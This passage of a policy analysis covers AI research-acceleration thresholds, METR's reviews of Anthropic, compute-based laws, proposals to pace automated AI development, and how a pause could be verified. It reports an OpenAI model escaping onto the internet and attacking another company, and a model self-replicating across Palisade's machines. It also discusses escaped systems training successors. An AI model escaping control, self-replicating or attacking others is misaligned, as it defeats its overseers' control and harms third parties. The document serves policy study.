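METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. A company doesn't yet have evidence from public use when it decides whether to release a model, and it never gets such evidence for a model it uses only internally.

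The review was also slow compared with the pace of model development. METR began on 6 March and delivered its final versions on 27 April, 52 days later. By then Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that the review did not cover. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it removed nothing. For METR's November investigation, Anthropic could redact material but not veto publication, and it redacted heavily.

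### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

The judgement became harder during 2026. In February, Anthropic (2026) warned that confidently ruling out that its earlier threshold for AI research had been met required assessments "more subjective than we would like". By August, it was less confident than before that progress had not yet doubled, SiliconANGLE reported. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document that American companies file before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to a passage that Cotra quotes.

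METR published its estimate of a 1.9-fold pace the same week, and Cotra concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic did not treat the threshold as crossed when it released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Mowshowitz (2026) objected to that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and described such judgements as gathering a lot of data and then going by feel.

METR tested Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was not certain (METR, 2026). This is consistent with Cotra, because either full automation or a doubled pace would reach the threshold. METR made these observations on 23 September, and the public could read them 47 days later.

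Cotra's reading fits the policy's wording better, because Anthropic counts a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Anthropic's reading is still possible, because 1.9 is less than 2 and other ways of analysing the data gave figures as low as 1.1. If Anthropic agreed with Cotra, it would have to give the public an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report and complete the other measures it has planned, but it would not automatically have to stop using Mythos 5.2 to build the next model.

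#### Why a doubling is hard to see

A company can't tell from one good model that its pace of progress has doubled. Suppose its models normally gain 3 points a quarter on some index, each measured score is typically off by about 2 points, and the pace then doubles to 6 points a quarter. Scores from three new models would typically be enough for the company to be confident that progress had sped up, but it would typically need five to be confident that the pace had risen by more than half. Those five models would take a year to appear, and by then the company would have made as much progress as it used to make in two years.

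More precise tests would let the company measure faster, but Kinniment and colleagues at METR report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. The company could also track earlier signs, such as algorithmic efficiency and how much it spends on each input to its research, as METR recommended in May.

Cyber thresholds have raised the same difficulty. In July 2026, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* reported a dispute over whether an OpenAI model had reached the Critical threshold when it escaped onto the internet and attacked another company. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network thought OpenAI should either count this as Critical or explain much better how the threshold works. Another view was that the model would have to find a more severe kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's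 operating system. The two sides agreed on much of what the model had done but disagreed about how to interpret the threshold's wording.

OpenAI later used a more cautious standard. It announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. A rule that applies whenever a company cannot rule out an ability takes effect earlier than one that requires proof, and it gives the company a reason to develop better tests, but it also produces more false alarms. Under such a rule, Anthropic's threshold for automated research would almost certainly have applied by November.

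### What scientists asked for and what the law requires

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed on a list of red lines for AI. One was that AI systems must not have the ability to replicate or improve themselves unless people explicitly approve and help. This limit covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. The scientists also called for countries to register models and training runs above certain levels of compute or capability.

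The nonbinding Beijing statement covers what systems are able to do as well as what they have done. By that standard, the model that copied itself across Palisade's four machines crossed the line for copying, at least against weak targets. People had told it to do so, but they gave it no help once it had started. The line for improvement is harder to apply. AI does much of the work on new models at Anthropic, but people approve the project and still make important decisions, so this meets the statement's condition for now.

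The EU's AI Act, adopted the same year, mentions models that copy themselves or train other models among the risks a developer may have to consider. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

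California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any further training. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes the possibility that a model evades its developer's control and causes mass casualties or very costly damage. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, uses the same compute threshold and gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident.

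GovAI notes that all three laws build on the companies' voluntary frameworks. Under California's law, a company can face a fine for breaking the rules in its published framework, but it still writes those rules and can change them if it publishes its reasons. A law like this would punish Anthropic for ignoring its threshold, but not for setting it too high.

Governments have also intervened more directly. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. Such an order controls who uses a model, but not what the model does inside the company that made it.

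#### Fixed numbers and falling requirements

A compute threshold is easy to check because a developer knows before a training run starts roughly how many operations it will take, and no one has to agree on what counts as a superhuman researcher. But the threshold stays fixed while methods improve. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about 15 months. If it rises 2.5-fold a year, that will take about two and a half years. In either case, lawmakers would have to cut the threshold tenfold over that period to keep covering models of the same ability.

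According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, already fall below California's threshold, so the law does not count them as "frontier models" regardless of their capabilities. Anthropic has to publish a framework if even one of its models is above the threshold, so the law still applies to the company. But it might not cover a smaller developer that copied the same methods.

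In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. It acknowledged that dangerous models may come to need less compute, and that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense. Such a threshold would be more relevant than one based on compute, but capabilities are harder to measure. Lawmakers could use both, with a low compute threshold to decide which models must be tested and a capability threshold to decide what happens after testing.

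None of these laws would apply to an AI system that had escaped its developer, because they place duties on companies. If such a system trained a successor on rented chips, it would not report the training.

### Proposals to slow automated research

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that would let people "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools would be useful even to people who disagree about when to slow down.

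Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause but called for a slowdown in September. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes legislation that would require leading developers to assess their risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. It would also let the government block risky training. A company with a much stronger new model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

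The wait between generations would limit how fast a chain of successors could grow, because research can't shorten it. If a company takes 120 days to build each generation, a 75-day wait lengthens the cycle to 195 days. If AI then cuts the building time to 10 days, the cycle still takes 85 days. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow at most four to six large steps a year.

The proposed period is also about as long as a serious investigation takes. METR spent 52 days on its review of the February risk report and 78 days inside Anthropic later in the year. So evaluators could finish one thorough study of each model before that model started work on its successor, but would have little time to correct anything they found. A fixed wait could fail if a company divided a large improvement into many small ones, none of which made the new model "much stronger". A limit on the total improvement over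 a year would prevent this, but it would require a reliable measure of improvement.

#### OpenAI's limits on perplexity

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web reported the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). The suggested measure, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

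perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next)

If a model gives the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and its reciprocal, the perplexity, is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would score 1, so a limit would bar a model from going below a set perplexity without further safeguards.

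Perplexity has advantages as a measure. Anyone with access to a model's probabilities can calculate it quickly without grading any answers, and unlike on ordinary tests, models don't reach the maximum score. It also usually improves smoothly as training runs grow.

Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures on perplexity four days later and offered to collaborate, but he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing code or running experiments without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. A company at the limit could therefore keep building more capable models by shifting its effort to reinforcement learning.

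That would be a serious flaw in a rule meant to slow self-improvement, because reinforcement learning is the kind of training that AI systems can most easily do by themselves. A company could also easily game the rule by training a model to predict the test text slightly worse while leaving its other skills alone. Keeping the test texts secret would make this harder, but not impossible. Perplexity might still be useful as one measure among several, especially for comparing models before reinforcement learning begins.

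#### The charge of regulatory capture

Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had supported Amodei's September call. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes the rules to benefit itself.

The charge has some basis. Mandatory assessments and resident evaluators cost a large company a tiny share of its budget but could be a heavy burden for a new competitor. A slowdown could also preserve the lead of whoever is ahead when it begins. Anthropic proposes exempting companies below certain levels of revenue and spending, which addresses the first concern but not the second. But the wait before using a much stronger model would delay the companies with the strongest models most, including Anthropic, and would let others catch up.

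A rule can benefit a company and also make people safer, so we can't tell from the companies' motives whether the rule would work. But those motives are a good reason not to let the companies decide alone what "much stronger" means or which evidence to withhold from the public.

### Could anyone verify a pause?

Large training runs are the easiest activity to verify. Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a record of the weights they were processing, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. The developer would then have to show which training run had produced those weights and that the run obeyed the rules.

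Sampling covers only the chips that inspectors know about, and whether it works depends mainly on the size of the violation. Suppose a company has a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them (1%) for a banned project. Inspectors who check 300 chips at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one used in the project (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the project uses only 100 chips, they have to check about 30,000 for the same chance. A pause on training leading models would therefore be much easier to verify than a ban on small experiments or short runs of further training.

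Amodei's wait would be harder to verify than a pause on training, because it restricts what a company does with a finished model. During the wait, the company might still use the new model to write code for its products. It could also use the model on the same chips to write code for the next training run, and inspectors could not distinguish the two uses by measuring compute. They would have to read records of what employees and agents asked the model to do. Even then, they would have to decide whether a faster data-processing program was a product improvement or a step towards a successor.

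The logs that Anthropic plans to keep could supply such records, but they would contain its most valuable secrets. The redactions in METR's November report show how much a company may withhold to protect that kind of information. Resident evaluators could read the logs and publish only whether the company had complied. The public would then have to trust the evaluators, who would have to trust that the logs were complete.

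Verification between countries would be even harder. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, which are only some months behind the leading American models, so a pause limited to American companies might soon erase their lead. An international agreement would need inspectors in American and Chinese data centres, or chips that could report on their own use without revealing anything else. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for work on such tools to begin before anyone agrees to a pause.

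Better verification would also make Anthropic's two commitments to delay more likely to apply. Both depend on strong evidence about competitors, which companies will rarely have without a way to inspect one another.
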